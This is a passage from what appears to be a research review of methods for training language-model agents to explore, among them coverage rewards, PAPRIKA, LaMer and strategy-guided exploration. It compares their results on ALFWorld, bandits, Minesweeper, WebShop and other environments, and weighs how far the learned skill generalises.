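The mix of task runs and exploration runs used in training affected the success rate. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded directly in 90.5% of tasks when trained with five task runs per exploration run, 84.6% with task runs alone, and 79.5% with five exploration runs per task run.

Mixed training also made failed runs less repetitive. The repeated-action rate fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the error-recovery rate rose from zero to 20.1%. The share of information-seeking actions rose from 1.0% to 7.5%, which is still low. The two models failed on different sets of tasks, so their rates are not directly comparable.

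### Familiar rooms with changed contents

The closest that Ye and colleagues came to testing an unfamiliar environment was to alter ALFWorld in three ways, with 274 tasks for each:

- **Moved objects:** A mug that would normally be on the kitchen counter might be in a bedroom drawer.
- **Changed conditions:** A container that is normally open might start closed.
- **Distractors:** A task that calls for one particular book might take place in a house with several others.

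The model trained only on tasks lost much of its performance. The model trained on both kinds of run lost less, and it did best when it explored first. An agent that relies on remembered locations should lose the most performance when objects are moved, so this result supports the claim that exploration helps when an agent's expectations are wrong. But the commands and task types were still those of ALFWorld.

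Exploring for only 10 steps did harm even when the explorer was the model trained on both kinds of run. Longer exploration could also hurt if it found little. In the test with up to 100 steps, every summary from explorers that covered less than 40% of an environment slightly lowered the second agent's success there, and every summary from those that covered more than 50% raised it. An incomplete summary may mislead the second agent because it doesn't show what is missing. For example, an agent that reads about three drawers without a mug may look in another room, even though the mug is in a fourth drawer that the explorer never opened. However, the better explorers were also stronger models, so they may have written clearer summaries.

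### Ten kinds of puzzle

Rewarding coverage requires access to the game's internal data. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead chose tasks that an agent can solve quickly only by gathering information well. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, customer service and a murder mystery.

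Llama 3.1 8B attempted most of the training tasks 20 times each, at a high temperature so that its attempts varied. The researchers first trained it to imitate its successful runs. For each task, they then paired the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one, and trained the model to prefer the better run. This training does not reward exploration for its own sake, so a question in twenty questions is valuable only if it helps the agent reach the answer sooner.

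Training on all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47% of its original value. The trained model also needed fewer turns, which suggests that it asked better questions. When the secret was prime numbers, it found the answer in eight turns, while the original model failed in all four of its 20-turn attempts. The trained model still asked some poor questions, such as whether an animal was a shark after learning that the animal was a mammal.

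To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. The test least like the training was a bandit in which the agent pressed buttons for 20 turns and then named the best one. The model's success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training.

That is a large gain, but the result is still modest. Pressing each of the five buttons four times and naming the one that gave a reward most often would be right about 76% of the time. Some of the gain may also come from fewer formatting mistakes rather than better exploration, since wrongly formatted answers counted as failures and several of the other games used the same answer format.

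The other results were mixed. The model improved on every held-out group in the main comparison, but only slightly on Mastermind, where the player deduces a four-digit code. It also improved on Wordle with longer and shorter words, which is much closer to the training tasks. On the bandits of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where the agent has to earn rewards throughout, the trained model had lower regret than the original when there were few arms, but the advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew.

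More practice at conversation doesn't explain the gains. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 ordinary chatbot conversations made it worse at these tasks.

### Getting credit for a useful failure

Ordinary RL gives an agent no credit for a failed attempt, even if the attempt reveals how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, all from the same starting state, and stops once it succeeds. After each failure, it writes a reflection, which goes into its prompt for the next attempt. Leaving aside a further discount within each attempt, an action's credit is

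reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

Success earns 10 points. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, its actions in the failed attempt share a credit of 6 points. Succeeding immediately still earns more, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose when it already knows what to do. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which training improves how an agent learns from one attempt to the next.

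The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and compared it to the same model trained with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary RL method they tested. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In WebShop, it looks for a product that matches a description. The table shows how often the agent had succeeded by the end of its first and third attempts.

| Environment | Ordinary RL, first | Ordinary RL, third | LaMer, first | LaMer, third |
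|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary RL agent in the table on the first attempt but much better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information. Part of LaMer's lead comes from memory, since the ordinary RL agent couldn't see its earlier attempts. When it could, its third-attempt scores were 47.9%, 60.4% and 74.0%, still well below LaMer's.

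Sokoban gives less insight into exploration because the whole board is visible, so an agent that improves there is learning from failed plans rather than uncovering hidden facts. LaMer also did not always do worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did better from the first attempt on both Sokoban and Minesweeper.

LaMer did best on Minesweeper when its prompt contained only its reflections. It reached 80.5% by the third attempt, compared with 69.5% with only the records of past moves and 74.4% with both.

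Jiang and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside the training set. On the hardest boards, which had more boxes or mines than those in training, LaMer led ordinary RL by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper. In ALFWorld, they trained the models on four types of household task and held out two. LaMer scored 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL. On placing two objects, LaMer scored 50.2% and ordinary RL 36.0%. However, cooling a mug in a fridge is much like heating it in a microwave, and heating was one of the training tasks. LaMer also led by 22 points on cleaning tasks, which both models had trained on, so its lead on the held-out tasks doesn't show a special advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

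*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar setup but rewards only the final episode, so the agent is free to experiment in earlier ones. It extends the approach to games with other players, and its agents also did well against opponents they had not met in training.

### Trying different plans during training

RL works poorly when successes are rare, because a model that never solves a task earns the same reward of zero on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. The method in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* addresses this problem by making the model explore during training. The model is then tested without the full procedure.

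Raising the temperature varies a model's actions, but often only superficially. On a phone screen, for example, the model may tap slightly different points on the same button. In strategy-guided exploration, the model first writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.0 or 1.2, then chooses an action at 0.6 or 0.7. This varies the plans while the model still carries out each one carefully. In a quarter of training runs, the prompt also includes a plan that failed earlier and an instruction to write a better or different one. The prompt can also include a plan that succeeded, though less often in most environments. The model is still rewarded only for completing the task.

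Before RL training, Qwen3-4B solved 69% of a set of hard programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Ordinary RL raised its single-attempt success rate to 64%, mostly by making it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Strategy-guided exploration raised the rate to 73%, so the model learned to solve some problems it had not solved in any of the 2,048 attempts. During training with this method, the model's programs also passed and failed more varied sets of tests, so they differed in behavior as well as wording.

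Those figures are for the training problems. The next table shows success on new ones, with a separately trained model for each environment.

| Environment | Untrained | Ordinary RL | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Using phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Rearranging a household | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

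The new tasks were other problems from the same collection, other houses, or other jobs in similar apps. The phone test had only 30 tasks, a few of them in apps not used in training. The models did not reflect on earlier plans during these tests, so the gains mostly show that exploring in training produces a more skilled agent, and don't show that the agent explores better when it meets something new.

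### How far the skill carries over

The table lists the most distant test of each method.

| Method | What training rewards | Most distant test | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage training | Facts discovered in some runs, success in others | ALFWorld with altered contents and rules | Smaller losses than after task training |
| PAPRIKA | Success in few turns | A bandit, after training on nine other groups | From 42.25% to 62.25% |
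| LaMer | Success now or in later attempts | Two new types of ALFWorld task | 23 and 14 points above ordinary RL |
| Strategy-guided exploration | Success, with varied plans in training | New phone tasks, some in new apps | 15 points above ordinary RL |

Only PAPRIKA tested models on a different kind of problem from those they were trained on, and its bandit result is the best evidence that models can learn a general skill. However, the bandit task still resembled the training tasks in that the model had to gather information over a few turns of text and then give an answer. The other three methods kept the same commands and similar goals, so a model could improve by learning more about the environment rather than by learning a general skill.

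None of these experiments put a model in an environment it had not trained in and measured its exploration separately from its success. PAPRIKA came close by measuring success on a held-out bandit, but that score also depends on how well the model interprets the results of its exploration. A more convincing test would train a model to explore in several environments, then measure its coverage of another with different commands and rules.

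Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefits may depend on model size. Strategy-guided exploration helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but barely helped one with 600 million, which could hardly solve any of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 already covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without training on coverage rewards, so such rewards can improve its coverage much less in these environments. Its score also suggests that RL on tasks does not always narrow exploration in a large model with broad training, although what that training included has not been made public.
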